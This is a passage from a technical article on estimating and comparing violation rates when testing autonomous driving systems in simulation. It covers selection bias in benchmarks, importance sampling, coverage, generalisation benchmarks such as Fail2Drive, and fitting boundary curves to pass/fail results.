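| Straight | 0.1% | 0.3% | 5.2% | 10.1% |
| T-junction | 2.4% | 2.9% | 4.7% | 11.1% |
| Merge | 5.4% | 6.7% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| Circular | 0.6% | 0.2% | 7.8% | 14.9% |

Across all seven kinds of road in the study, the violation rate was 0.1 to 5.4 percent with random manoeuvres and 9.3 to 14.9 percent with MARL-OT. Using MARL-OT also obscured the difference between the straight road and the merge. Random manoeuvres caused one violation in 1,000 runs on the straight road and 54 at the merge, while MARL-OT caused about 101 and 111. A developer who saw only the MARL-OT results would not know that the merge is much more dangerous for this system than the straight road when manoeuvres are random.

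None of these figures estimates the violation rate in real traffic. Even the cars that choose a random manoeuvre at every step don't drive like people. Liang and Zheng also count "extremely abnormal" trajectories as violations, which takes judgement. One example is an ego vehicle that stayed still after two other cars crashed beside it. Five experienced testers rated the MARL-OT scenarios as realistic, with a median above 4 out of 5 on every road, but realistic scenarios can still be very rare, as three cars closing in on a fourth probably is.

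The initial scenarios can also affect how many violations a search tool finds, even when they are all on the same map. Yang, Zhou and Chen found this in *Empirical Evaluation of Simulation-based Fuzz Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, which compared five tools in more than 500 hours of experiments. Even tools that use the same violation criteria are therefore hard to compare unless they start with the same scenarios.

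### Selecting cases that have already caused crashes

Benchmarks often keep the hardest test cases and discard the rest. An early example is *SafeBench* (2022), which Xu, Ding and colleagues built on CARLA. They used four generators to produce 3,140 test cases based on eight kinds of pre-crash situation. They then ran four simple driving models, trained by reinforcement learning, on every case and kept the 2,352 in which at least two models crashed.

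Xu and colleagues then tested the same four models on the selected cases. If each model behaves the same way when it repeats a case, the selection alone guarantees an average collision rate of at least 50 percent. Three of the models had rates of 60, 78 and 83 percent. These rates can help compare the models, but they are high mostly because of how the cases were selected.

SafeBench's best-known figure is 85.5 percent, which Xu and colleagues report as the share of one generator's test cases that also cause collisions in driving systems the generator had not seen. In their results, however, it is the share of that generator's cases that passed the selection, which means that at least two of those same four models crashed. The models received only four numbers as input, such as their speed and whether a vehicle was ahead. The figure therefore gives little idea of how many of the cases would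 cause collisions in a current driving system.

The comparison between models isn't entirely reliable either. In ordinary traffic, a model trained with a method called SAC had the highest overall score, 0.833, followed by a model trained with PPO, at 0.819. On the selected cases, the PPO model came first with 0.622 and the SAC model last with 0.497. The PPO model could be better at handling danger, but some of the generators needed a stand-in driving model to attack, and Xu and colleagues used a SAC model for this, so those test cases may have targeted its weaknesses.

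The same bias arises whenever a tester searches for failures in system A and then runs the resulting cases with system B. If B fails 40 of 100 cases that A failed, this does not show that B is safer, because the tester included only cases that A failed. The tester should also search for failures in B, using the same computing time, and run those cases with A.

### Counting distinct violations

Searches often find the same failure repeatedly because they tend to produce near-copies of their best test cases. Li and colleagues describe an extreme case involving DoppelTest, a tool that lets several copies of the driving system meet in traffic. Of 330 scenarios, 52 ended in accidents, a rate of 16 percent, but only four of the 52 were distinct. The other 48 differed from those four only in objects that did not affect the ego vehicle's decisions.

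The 278 scenarios without an accident may also contain duplicates, so replacing 52 with 4 does not give a corrected rate of 4 in 330. Whether to remove duplicates depends on how the tester obtained the cases. In a random sample from the operational distribution, 48 similar accidents are evidence that this kind of accident is common, so they should all count. If a search tool found them, they may show only that it spent most of its time on similar scenarios.

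Cheng and colleagues designed BehAVExplor to avoid such repetition. It divides the trace of each run into one-second windows, summarises quantities such as speed and heading in each window, and sorts the windows into ten groups of similar behaviour. Each trace becomes a sequence of group labels. BehAVExplor keeps a passing test case to modify further if its sequence differs enough from all earlier ones, even if the run was not especially dangerous.

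The researchers tested this by switching the feature off. When Apollo had to turn left at a junction without traffic lights, BehAVExplor found an average of 87.8 violations in 12 hours without the feature and 78.0 with it. But the number of distinct violations rose from 4.6 to 8.0 with the feature, which makes that version better for a developer looking for faults.

The number of distinct violations depends on how failures are grouped. Cheng and colleagues inspected the failures by hand and sorted them by the ego vehicle's behaviour and the apparent cause into 16 classes: eight kinds of collision, four ways of touching an illegal line and four ways of missing the destination. In three of the collision classes, Apollo mispredicted other vehicles' movements. It ignored the motion of slow vehicles, misjudged partly hidden ones, or expected a turning car to go straight. Grouping by the module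 at fault would merge these three classes and leave 14 in total. Separating collisions with buses from collisions with cars could produce more than 16. Counts of distinct violations are therefore comparable between tools only if the same people sorted the failures by the same rule.

### Correcting for deliberately difficult cases

If a tester knows how often each test case would occur in use, a statistical method called importance sampling can turn results from deliberately difficult cases into an estimate of the rate in use. The tester gives each run a weight,

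w = frequency in use / frequency in the test,

and then adds up the weights of the runs with a violation and divides by the number of all runs. A violation in a scenario that the test contains too often thus counts for less than one.

Suppose the tester spends 10,000 runs on the three types from the first table, but assigns half of them to pedestrians:

| Logical scenario | Runs | Violations | Weight | Weighted violations |
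|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 2,000 | 2 | 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5 | 9 |
| Cut-in | 3,000 | 60 | 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.3 | 18 |
| Pedestrian | 5,000 | 1,500 | 0.01 / 0.50 = 0.02 | 30 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,562 | | 57 |

The unweighted violation rate is 15.6 percent. The weighted rate is 57 / 10,000 = 0.57 percent, the same as the rate in use.

The method saves the most runs when failures are rare and the tester knows which conditions cause them. Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 starts with a gap under 10 metres, and the system crashes in a fifth of those cut-ins but in no others. The true crash probability is 1 in 50,000, so 10,000 ordinary cut-ins would probably contain no crash. If the tester instead draws half of the 10,000 from gaps under 10 metres, about 1,000 will end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, and the estimate is 1,000 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or 1 in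 50,000.

Concentrating on hard cases doesn't always help this much. In the three-type example, the 10,000 runs give an estimate only as precise as about 12,000 runs drawn from ordinary traffic would, because it still depends heavily on two violations in car-following. The best division gives about 61 percent of the runs to car-following, 27 percent to cut-ins and 12 percent to pedestrians. With that division, about 3,800 runs would be as precise as 10,000 drawn from ordinary traffic.

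The most basic problem with importance sampling is that the weights depend on how often each situation occurs in real use, which the tester may not know accurately. If pedestrians step out twice as often as the tester believes, their weight should be 0.04 instead of 0.02, and running more tests will not reveal the error. Zhao and colleagues add that these frequencies change over time, for instance with new roads and roadworks, so weights that were once correct can become outdated.

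The tester may also miss a region where the system fails. If the system brakes late for cars towing boats and no test case includes one, the estimate omits these failures, and its confidence interval does not widen to account for them. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that importance sampling may consistently underestimate the risk of complex systems.

Very large weights cause a similar problem even if the test covers every region. Suppose the tester assigns only 100 of the 10,000 runs to car-following, so that each has a weight of 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. There is a 90 percent chance that these runs contain no violation, and the estimate is then too low, at about 0.48 percent. A single violation among them adds 90 / 10,000, or 0.9 percentage points, and raises the estimate to about 1.4 percent. The average over many such experiments is correct, but a tester performs only one and will probably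 get a figure that is too low. Drawing half of all runs from the operational distribution prevents this, because no weight can then exceed 2. The tester should also report the largest weight among the violations, so that readers can see whether the result depends on one or two runs.

### Finding faults by scenario or by mileage

Zhao and colleagues show that search methods and hand-picked scenarios, which are mainly meant to find faults, don't always find them better than long drives through ordinary traffic. They treat driving for distance as a random draw of scenarios from the operational distribution, and compare it with scenario-based testing, in which the tester assigns a number of test cases to each logical scenario.

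Their model assumes that the driving system has one fault, which causes a failure with probability q per scenario in use. If testing triggers the fault, the developers remove it completely and introduce no new one. After t scenarios of mileage-based testing, the expected probability of failure is

q · (1 − q)^t,

because the fault remains only if none of the t scenarios triggered it. For scenario-based testing it is

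q · (1 − d₁)^t₁ · (1 − d₂)^t₂ · … · (1 − dₙ)^tₙ,

where tᵢ is the number of test cases of type i and dᵢ is the chance that one of them triggers the fault.

Each method works better in one of the following two cases. The tester has 3,000 scenarios to run and can either draw them from traffic or divide them equally among the same three types. In one case the fault affects 0.3 percent of pedestrian scenarios, and in the other it affects 0.1 percent of car-following scenarios.

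| Fault | Failures per 100,000 scenarios before testing | Expected after mileage-based testing | Expected after scenario-based testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians only | 3 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Car-following only | 90 | 6 | 33 |

Ordinary traffic contains only about 30 pedestrian scenarios in 3,000, so mileage-based testing has a 91 percent chance of missing the first fault. Scenario-based testing runs 1,000 of them and misses it only 5 percent of the time. With the second fault, traffic supplies about 2,700 chances to find it and the equal division only 1,000, so mileage-based testing does better. In general, scenario-based testing wins if the type that contains the fault makes up much less than 1/n of traffic, and loses if it makes up much more. (One sentence in the paper reverses the second result, but the inequality leads to this one.)

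If the fault can appear in every type, as a perception error might, dividing the tests by type does not help by itself. Scenario-based testing is then better only if its test cases trigger the fault more often than ordinary driving does. Testers often achieve this by choosing harder cases, which the example above leaves out. The model also compares equal numbers of scenarios, not equal amounts of time, and a long drive includes many kilometres where little happens.

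The number of faults found is a poor measure of progress for the same reason. In the example, fixing the pedestrian fault prevents at most 3 failures per 100,000 scenarios, while fixing the car-following fault prevents 90. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60 percent of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of normal use. A team could fix dozens of such faults and barely change the violation rate in use, although a rare fault may still be severe.

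### Whether equal coverage gives equal scores

Many testers try to avoid the problem of choosing cases by aiming for full coverage of roads, manoeuvres or parameter ranges. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, set a condition that a coverage measure should meet. If two sets of test cases X₁ and X₂ have the same coverage, their scores should be about the same:

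coverage(X₁) = coverage(X₂) implies score(X₁) ≈ score(X₂),

with a margin of error that the theory behind the method should supply. Without this property, a statement such as "the system passed 97 percent of a test set with full coverage" tells readers little, since another set with full coverage might give 80 percent.

A coarse measure can easily break the condition. Suppose a tester divides the initial gap in a cut-in into 5-metre steps and counts a step as covered after one test case. The ego vehicle that always brakes at 3 seconds crashes at a gap of 36 metres but not at 39. Both gaps cover the step from 35 to 40 metres, but a test set with the 36-metre gap records a failure there, while one with the 39-metre gap records a pass.

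Narrower steps would help if driving systems behaved consistently. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li and colleagues checked eight open driving systems for two kinds of consistency. The first, which they call rationality, means that a system that passes a difficult test case also passes easier versions of it. They used junctions, merges and lane changes where the ego vehicle had to give way, and made the task easier by moving the approaching car or the car in front further away. Five of the eight systems, Apollo and all four end-to-end systems, were not rational. Some crashed in an easier case after passing a harder one, and Apollo sometimes waited at a merge when it had more than enough room to go.

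The other property, determinacy, means that a system started from the middle of an earlier successful run finishes as that run did. None of the eight systems had this property when accelerating, and only one had it when braking. For example, Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 m/s when it began braking at that speed than when it had begun at 30 m/s and slowed to 27.5 m/s. A tester who sees the car stop safely from 30 m/s therefore cannot assume that it will also stop safely if started at a lower speed from a point on the same path.

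Li and colleagues also report that systems can pass a test case and fail the same one after the tester rotates the whole scene on the map, a change that should not affect the outcome. These results weaken any coverage measure that treats similar test cases as interchangeable, and they lead Li and colleagues to conclude that current methods cannot give strong guarantees. They recommend designing driving systems to be rational and determinate, but concede that it is hard to see how to ensure rationality in an end-to-end system.

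Yang and colleagues found that the share of map locations a tool's scenarios reach usefully supplements the count of distinct violations, because it indicates how varied the scenarios are. Code coverage, the share of the program's instructions that the tests execute, did not distinguish good search tools from poor ones, even with the modular system Autoware.

Random samples from a stated distribution meet the condition in a limited sense, because two samples of the same size should give similar violation rates, within a margin given by the confidence interval. For any other method, a tester can check the condition by building two test sets with equal coverage and running the same driving system on both. If the system fails 4 percent of one set and 15 percent of the other, and chance cannot explain the difference, the coverage measure omits something that affects the driving.

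## Comparing violation rates on familiar and changed scenarios

One set of test cases may give a lower violation rate than another because it resembles the driving system's training data. A learned system can pass familiar scenarios by repeating memorised responses, so a low rate on them doesn't show whether it can handle unfamiliar ones. The model in *PlanT 2.0* completes about 84 percent of Bench2Drive's routes without a fault, on the same types of scenario as in its training data. But when the researchers edited a scene with roadworks, they found that the model was reacting to the traffic cones and not to the obstruction. It planned to swerve when they moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, and planned no avoidance when they removed the cones but left the obstacle in place. It had also memorised the shape of a lane change. When the researchers placed it closer to the obstacle than usual,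 it planned the same gentle curve, which would have caused a collision.

A higher rate on new scenarios is also hard to interpret, because the new scenarios may be harder for any driver. *Safe2Drive* (2026) tested SimLingo, a driving model that uses one front camera and a language model, on 75 routes through work zones. SimLingo failed 60 percent of them, compared with 33 percent of Bench2Drive's routes. Without comparable familiar routes, nobody can tell whether SimLingo failed more often because the work zones were unfamiliar or because they were difficult.

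The remedy is to pair each familiar scenario with a copy in which one thing has changed. If F is the share of runs that fail, the generalisation gap is

gap = F(changed) − F(familiar).

Both scenarios in a pair have the same road and surrounding traffic, so these cannot explain the difference in violation rates. The tester still has to check that the change did not make the scenario impossible, or much harder even for a driver who has seen it before.

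### Fail2Drive

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, built a benchmark of this kind in CARLA and published it in April 2026. It has 200 routes, averaging 219 metres, which form 100 pairs. The familiar route in each pair uses a standard CARLA scenario or an ordinary stretch of driving. The changed route has the same location, starting points and traffic, but contains one of 17 new classes of scenario. These fall into four groups:

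| What changes | Example | Average fall in combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Something irrelevant appears | Roadworks beside the road | 4% |
| An obstacle to drive around looks different | Roadworks without the warning sign | 34% |
| Something to slow down for looks different | An animal crosses instead of a pedestrian | 7% |
| The ego vehicle has to behave in a new way | The whole road is blocked | 54% |

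The combined score is the harmonic mean of the driving score and the success rate. The drops are averages over the four models that did best on the familiar routes.

The researchers tested seven learned models with three random seeds each. The benchmark's rules forbid training on its changed scenarios. PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects from the simulator. The other six models use cameras, and TransFuser++ also uses lidar. On average, success rates were 22.8 percent lower on the changed scenarios than on the familiar routes. The table shows failure rates calculated from the published success rates.

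| Driving system | Failures, familiar routes | Failures, changed routes | Rise in points | Ratio of failures | Relative fall in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 60.9% | 68.6% | 7.7 | 1.13 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 63.7% | 72.4% | 8.7 | 1.14 | 24.0% |
| Orion | 48.0% | 54.0% | 6.0 | 1.13 | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 29.3% | 43.3% | 14.0 | 1.48 | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 20.7% | 45.0% | 24.3 | 2.17 | 30.6% |
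| TransFuser++ | 21.5% | 38.9% | 17.4 | 1.81 | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 15.0% | 42.0% | 27.0 | 2.80 | 31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | 3.0% | 4.7% | 1.7 | 1.57 | 1.8% |

The average failure rate of the seven learned models rises from 37 to 52 percent, so the headline figure of 22.8 percent corresponds to about 15 more failures per 100 routes, not 23.

The expert in the last row is a program with hand-written rules and complete data about the scene. The researchers extended it to handle the new scenarios. Its low failure rate shows that almost all the changed routes can be driven without a fault. The routes may still be harder for a system that relies on cameras, since a printed picture cannot fool a program that is given the position of every object. A failure by the expert would not prove a route impossible either. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) ran the same expert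 on a road where a vending machine stuck out into the lane. The expert hit the machine in every run, although their measurements showed enough room to pass in every test case.

### Which measure of the gap to use

The measures in the table can rank the same two models differently. UniAD lost a larger share of its successes than TransFuser++, 24.0 percent against 22.2 percent. But its failure rate rose by only half as many percentage points, and the ratio of its failure rate on changed routes to that on familiar routes was also much lower. UniAD already failed 64 percent of the familiar routes, so it had few successes to lose.

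The failure rate on the changed routes matters most when choosing a system for unfamiliar conditions. TransFuser++ has the lowest rate among the seven learned models and UniAD the highest, even though UniAD has the smaller gap. The 3-point difference between TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0 is only three routes in 100, so differences this small mean little.

The rise in percentage points is the number of extra failures that the changes cause per 100 changed routes, and a tester can weight it by how often such changes occur. If one route in 50 contained a change like those in Fail2Drive, SimLingo's overall failure rate would rise from 20.7 percent to about 21.2 percent (20.7 + 24.3/50).

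The ratio shows how far off the familiar rate would be as a prediction of the changed rate. PlanT 2.0 fails 2.8 times as often on changed routes as on familiar ones. But the ratio becomes large whenever the familiar rate is small, so it can make a good system look bad. A system that failed 5 percent of the familiar routes and 25 percent of the changed ones would have a ratio of 5, higher than any in the table, yet it would fail fewer changed routes than any of the seven learned models there.

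The relative fall in success shows how much of a model's ability survives the change. *BLUE* (2026), which presents another driving model, gives the formula as

100 · (S_changed − S_familiar) / S_familiar,

where S is the success rate or the driving score. For SimLingo's success rate this is 100 · (55.0 − 79.3) / 79.3, or −30.6 percent.

All three comparisons use totals, which don't show whether the model did better after the change in some pairs. On obstacles that looked different, UniAD's combined score rose from about 7 to 13 and Orion's from 23 to 34. Orion's overall gap of 6 points could come from six pairs that went from success to failure, or from twelve such pairs and six that went from failure to success. With one run of each route, a paired test would give a p-value of 0.03 in the first case and 0.24 in the second. A benchmark should therefore publish the result of each pair.

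### Failures that are not safety violations

Fail2Drive uses Bench2Drive's success rate, which treats any infraction as a failure, so some failures have little to do with safety. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) found that collisions account for roughly 80 percent of SimLingo's failed routes on Bench2Drive, and the rest have other causes.

The simulator's scoring rules can affect the gap between familiar and changed scenarios. When Fail2Drive covered parts of stop signs with textures such as snow or stickers, SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6 to 33 percent of these scenarios. SimLingo still recognised the signs but stopped further from the line, which CARLA penalised. A car that waits properly at a blockage but doesn't set off again would also fail the route.

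The published success rates don't separate collisions from other failures, so the table shows gaps in overall failure rates rather than in rates of unsafe behaviour. To measure a gap in safety, a tester has to apply the same violation criterion to the familiar and changed scenarios in every pair.

### Blocked roads and printed walls

The models did worst when the correct response was to stop and wait. In one class of scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales block the entire road, and the simulator removes them after the ego vehicle has waited 60 seconds. PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 69.5 percent, even though the model receives the obstacles' true positions. TransFuser++'s score fell by 26.7 percent, the least of the four strongest models. In one collision, TransFuser++ had detected the vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive on at full speed.

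In another class, a wall stands across the road, usually with a full-size picture of a road on it. All four models fell from a combined score of around 100 to zero. In one run SimLingo followed the road in the picture, and in another it changed lanes to get around the wall and crashed. TransFuser++ also failed, although its lidar measures the distance to a wall whatever is printed on it. The pictures cannot be the whole explanation, because one of the walls shows only bricks and a score of zero means the models failed there too.

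These large falls overstate the effect of unfamiliarity, because the familiar version of a blocked road is the same road without the obstacle. The changed scenario therefore adds a new task as well as an unfamiliar sight. A system that had never learned to stop for stationary objects would show the same fall even if the obstacle looked ordinary. The same problem affects the scenarios in which pedestrians walk along the lane ahead of the ego vehicle. SimLingo collided in 87 percent of these cases, but the familiar routes have no pedestrians there.

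Pairs that require the same manoeuvre on both routes give clearer evidence. Roadworks block the lane with or without a warning sign, but when the researchers removed the sign, TransFuser++'s combined score fell from 33 to zero and SimLingo's fell from 76 to 56. PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to zero without the cones, which confirms in closed-loop driving what the edited scenes had suggested. In another CARLA scenario, an emergency vehicle takes the ego vehicle's right of way. When an ordinary car did this instead, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had noticeably more collisions.

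### Changing several conditions at once

Fail2Drive makes one change per route, but a drive through a city on a wet night may differ from the training data in several ways. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (February 2026), Mallak and Maalouf varied five factors: rural or urban surroundings, season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They changed up to three at once and ran 100 episodes per condition in VISTA, a simulator that builds its scenes from recorded drives.

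An episode succeeds if the car keeps going for 200 steps without an event that ends the run early. At 30 steps per second, 200 steps take less than seven seconds, so the results are not comparable with Fail2Drive's.

Averaged over the models, changing from rural to urban roads lowered the success rate by about 31 points, as did changing from day to night. Replacing cars with animals lowered it by about 10 points, and rain by about 7. But the effect of several changes together is not the sum of their separate effects. The table shows the failure rates of one model, which uses image features from BLIP-2, a large pretrained network, and was trained to drive on rural roads on dry summer days.

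| Test condition | Changes | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rural, dry, day (as in training) | 0 | 0% |
| Rural, dry, night | 1 | 7.9% |
| Urban, dry, day | 1 | 39.4% |
| Urban, dry, night | 2 | 15.2% |
| Urban, rain, day | 2 | 19.3% |

If the effects added up, the model would fail about 47 percent of urban night episodes, but it failed 15 percent. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting makes up for some of the darkness. The recordings may also differ in other ways, since the urban day and night scenes may show different streets. Other combinations lowered success sharply, such as changing from spring to summer and from day to night together, which lowered it by 81 percentage points on average.

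The number of changes is a poor guide to difficulty. The BLIP-2 model failed 11.0, 12.5 and 10.2 percent of episodes with one, two and three changes respectively. These are averages over five, seven and three different conditions, and the three-change average leaves out the urban daytime scenes in dry weather that caused the most failures, so its lower rate may not mean that a third change helps. A simpler model without pretrained features got steadily worse, failing 37, 44 and 51 percent of episodes.

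### Changing how other drivers behave

A test can also keep the scene the same and change how the other drivers behave. In their benchmark BehaviorBench (May 2026), Distelzweig and colleagues ran planners through the same 1,000 busy scenarios with several kinds of surrounding traffic. They compared a planner that had learned by self-play, driving among copies of itself, with PDM, which uses hand-written rules and had not trained on any of this traffic. The table shows the share of scenarios with an at-fault collision.

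| Surrounding traffic | Self-play planner | Rule-based planner |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play planner | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Simple car-following rules | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| A model that imitates human drivers | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Recorded traffic that doesn't react | 21.2% | 3.1% |

The self-play planner is safer than the rule-based planner when driving among copies of itself, but more dangerous in the other three kinds of traffic in the table. The researchers also tested both planners among deliberately cautious drivers, where the self-play planner did better (5.1 percent against 6.9 percent). Longer training did not solve the problem. At every stage the researchers checked, the self-play planner's collision rate was about ten times higher in the car-following traffic than among its copies.

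Comparing the two planners helps to separate the effect of unfamiliar traffic from the effect of harder traffic. Recorded traffic is harder for any planner because it doesn't react. When it replaces the self-play traffic, the violation rate rises by 2.2 points for the rule-based planner and 20.7 points for the self-play planner, so most of the self-play planner's increase probably comes from unfamiliarity. The comparison is imperfect because the rule-based planner reached its goal in less than a third of the scenarios and so avoided many of the encounters that lead to collisions.

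In 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios, which were mostly easier, switching from self-play traffic to car-following traffic raised the self-play planner's collision rate from 0.3 to 1.4 percent and the rule-based planner's from 0.2 to 1.2 percent. Both rates rose by almost the same amount, so the results give no evidence that unfamiliarity mattered in these scenarios. A tester who looked only at the self-play planner might have blamed its training for the increase.

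### Training towns and validation towns

CARLA's leaderboard provides training routes in one simulated town, Town 12, and validation routes in another, Town 13. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* compares TransFuser++'s collisions per kilometre in the two:

| Collisions per kilometre | Town 12 (training) | Town 13 (validation) |
|---|---|---|
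| With vehicles | 1.21 | 1.63 |
| With pedestrians | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Collisions with vehicles are 35 percent more frequent in the validation town, Town 13, and collisions with pedestrians are nearly seven times as frequent. The exact figures are uncertain because the two Town 13 rates add up to 1.83, while the paper's main results list 1.647 for all collisions there. Town 13 also has different roads and routes, so some of the rise may come from harder driving conditions.

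*PlanT 2.0* avoids this problem by keeping the test routes the same and changing the training data. The model's normalised driving score on the Town 13 validation routes was 28.6 when its training data included that town and 13.4 when it didn't. TransFuser++'s score fell from 4.94 to 2.12. Road difficulty can't explain either drop, since the routes were identical. But almost 40 percent of PlanT 2.0's training data came from Town 13, and the researchers replaced it by repeating data from other towns, so the version trained without Town 13 also had less varied training data. New data from other towns would have been a fairer replacement.

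### Leaks and untested changes

A changed scenario no longer tests how a system handles unfamiliar situations once developers have used it to improve that system. In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added programmed skills, such as steering around an obstacle, to existing driving models and revised these skills using records of runs on Fail2Drive. The revised system's success rates on Fail2Drive therefore don't show how well it handles unfamiliar scenarios. The researchers used no runs from another benchmark, Longest6, in their revisions, and on that benchmark their system raised the driving score of a model called AutoMoT from 25 to 52. Some of the improvement therefore carries over to new routes, although Longest6 tests simpler driving and has none of Fail2Drive's strange obstacles. Zhong and colleagues reduced SimLingo's failure rate on Fail2Drive's changed routes from 45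 to 37 percent with further training on CARLA's public training routes. This improvement is better evidence of generalisation because the training included none of Fail2Drive's changed scenarios.

It can be hard to detect whether test scenarios have leaked into a model's training data. Fail2Drive allows models pretrained on large collections of images and text, and Gerstenecker and colleagues accept that nobody can trace all the data these models were trained on. They chose situations that are unlikely to appear in real driving data, but such situations are also less typical of what a car will meet.

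Each of the 17 classes has only about six pairs, so its individual result is imprecise. The average also depends on which classes the researchers included. More printed walls would have widened the gap, and more roadworks beside the road would have narrowed it. A confidence interval doesn't account for this choice, because the researchers picked the changes by hand. A system that passes all 100 changed routes could still brake late for a car towing a boat, or fail when two changes it handles separately occur together.

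## Finding the conditions under which violations begin

Fail2Drive compares a familiar scenario with a changed copy, which shows whether the change causes more violations but not how large the change has to be before violations begin. To find out, a tester can vary one measured factor in small steps, keep the rest of the scene the same, and estimate the probability of a violation at each step.

Suppose the ego vehicle drives between two parked cars, and touching either one counts as a violation. The tester runs the simulation ten times at each of five gap widths. The last column comes from a curve fitted to the results.

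| Free width | Runs with contact | Fitted probability of contact |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 m | 10 of 10 | 97% |
| 2.6 m | 8 of 10 | 86% |
| 2.8 m | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| 3.0 m | 2 of 10 | 14% |
| 3.2 m | 0 of 10 | 3% |

The violation rate over all 50 runs is 50 percent. Adding five wider corridors in which the car never hits anything would halve that rate, but it would not change the width at which the car begins to hit things.

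### The logistic curve and its midpoint

The usual curve for such data is the logistic curve,

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(β(x − x\*))),

where x is the width and P(x) the probability of contact. At x = x\* the probability is exactly one half, and β sets how steeply it falls. A computer finds the values of x\* and β that make the observed results most likely, which here are 2.8 metres and 8.9 per metre.

The crossing point x\* is convenient for comparing systems, but it is not a safe width, because the car still hits something half the time. The same curve puts the probability of contact at 1 percent for a width of 3.3 metres. No run tested that width, so this figure depends on the assumed shape of the curve. That shape would be wrong if, for instance, the system also failed one run in ten for reasons unrelated to width, because the true curve would then level off at 10 percent instead of zero.

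Resampling gives a confidence interval for x\*. Redrawing the ten results at each width and refitting the curve each time gives an interval of about 2.7 to 2.9 metres. With three runs per width instead of ten, the interval would be nearly twice as wide. Wichmann and Hill, who fit such curves to data on human perception, show that the placement of the test points strongly affects how reliable these intervals are. For example, testing five widths between 3.5 and 4 metres would have given almost no information about where contact begins.

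Unlike an average, a curve can also be applied to places with a different mix of widths. If 70 percent of a town's narrow passages are 3.2 metres wide, 20 percent are 3.0 and 10 percent are 2.8, the curve predicts contact in about 10 percent of them. In an older town where the shares are 40, 30 and 30 percent, it predicts contact in 20 percent. These predictions assume that only width matters.

### When the curve never crosses one half

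Bulat and colleagues applied this method to driving systems in CARLA and set rules for results that don't fit a curve. Sometimes the outcome changes completely between two neighbouring values. For example, the rule-based expert stopped at every corridor up to 3.02 metres wide and drove through every one that was 3.26 metres or wider. Any steep curve between those widths fits equally well, so they report the two widths as a bracket and the midpoint, 3.14 metres, as the boundary.

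If the observed rate never crosses one half, the tester has no boundary to report and should instead give the range tested, the rate within it and an interval for that rate. For example, SimLingo tried to drive between the parked cars in all 36 runs, even when the cars blocked the road completely. Its attempt rate is 100 percent, with a Wilson interval of 90 to 100 percent.

### Attempting a passage and passing without contact

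Collision counts alone do not distinguish a car that refuses to enter a wide corridor from one that drives through it properly. Bulat and colleagues therefore estimate one curve for the probability that the system attempts the passage and another for the probability that it passes without contact. Where the first curve is higher, the system attempts passages that it cannot complete without contact.

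They tested seven driving systems on seven scenario families, each of which varies one factor. They ran every test case with three traffic seeds.

| Scene | What varies | Test cases | When stopping is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parked cars | Free width, from 3.64 m to fully closed | 12 | At the four narrowest widths |
| Vending machine opposite street barriers | Free width, from 3.06 to 2.32 m | 10 | Never |
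| Vending machine at the lane edge | Intrusion into the lane, from 0.49 to 0.68 m | 12 | Never |
| Vending machine and two bins | Intrusion, up to 1.09 m | 12 | Never |
| One roadside object, 0.5 m into the lane | The type of object | 14 | Never |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | Speed of the oncoming cars | 11 | When the gap is too short |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | Spacing of the oncoming cars | 11 | When the gap is too short |

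A corridor counts as "blocked" if it is narrower than 2.30 metres and "passable" otherwise, regardless of whether any driver got through. That threshold is the simulated car's width of 1.84 metres plus an allowance for its mirrors and a safety margin on each side.

For the left turns, Bulat and colleagues measured the gaps in the recorded traffic, because congestion can stretch the planned ones. A gap is usable if a car starting from a standstill could cross with half a second to spare. If even a car already rolling could not cross with that margin, the correct decision is to wait. They scored the gaps between these two limits separately.

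### Scoring the decision to stop

In the blocked corridors, the wrong decision often earned a higher driving score, as the score's formula allows. SimLingo made contact in all 12 of its runs there and averaged 52.2, while the three systems that stopped every time averaged 37.8 to 40.6.

BridgeDrive, another learned system, is an exception. It also made contact in all 12 runs but averaged only 36.1. One of its runs at the fully closed corridor scored 54.5, while the other eleven averaged about 34. Scores for pushing through therefore vary widely from run to run.

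Bulat and colleagues propose a measure called decision accuracy, which gives equal weight to the two kinds of test case:

DA = ½ · [P(clean pass | passable) + P(stop | blocked)].

For left turns, a "passable" gap is one the car can use, and a "blocked" gap is one where it should wait. A system that always stops scores 0.5, and one that always goes scores at most 0.5. A system gets no credit for entering a passable corridor if it scrapes the side.

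The expert stopped in every blocked corridor, but the published averages imply that it drove through only four of the eight passable ones. Its decision accuracy with the parked cars is therefore ½ · (0.5 + 1) = 0.75. Its driving score of 59.2 in the same family was the lowest of the seven systems.

The last two columns of the next table are averages over the three families in which stopping is sometimes correct. TFv6 is a newer relative of TransFuser++. The PlanT 2.0 figures are for the first of three trained versions.

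| Driving system | Stops in blocked corridors | Driving score in blocked corridors | Waits when the gap is too short | Average driving score | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based expert | 12 of 12 | 37.8 | 13 of 29 | 79.8 | 0.74 |
| TFv6 | 12 of 12 | 39.1 | 6 of 29 | 75.5 | 0.60 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 3 of 12 | 44.0 | 0 of 29 | 72.6 | 0.56 |
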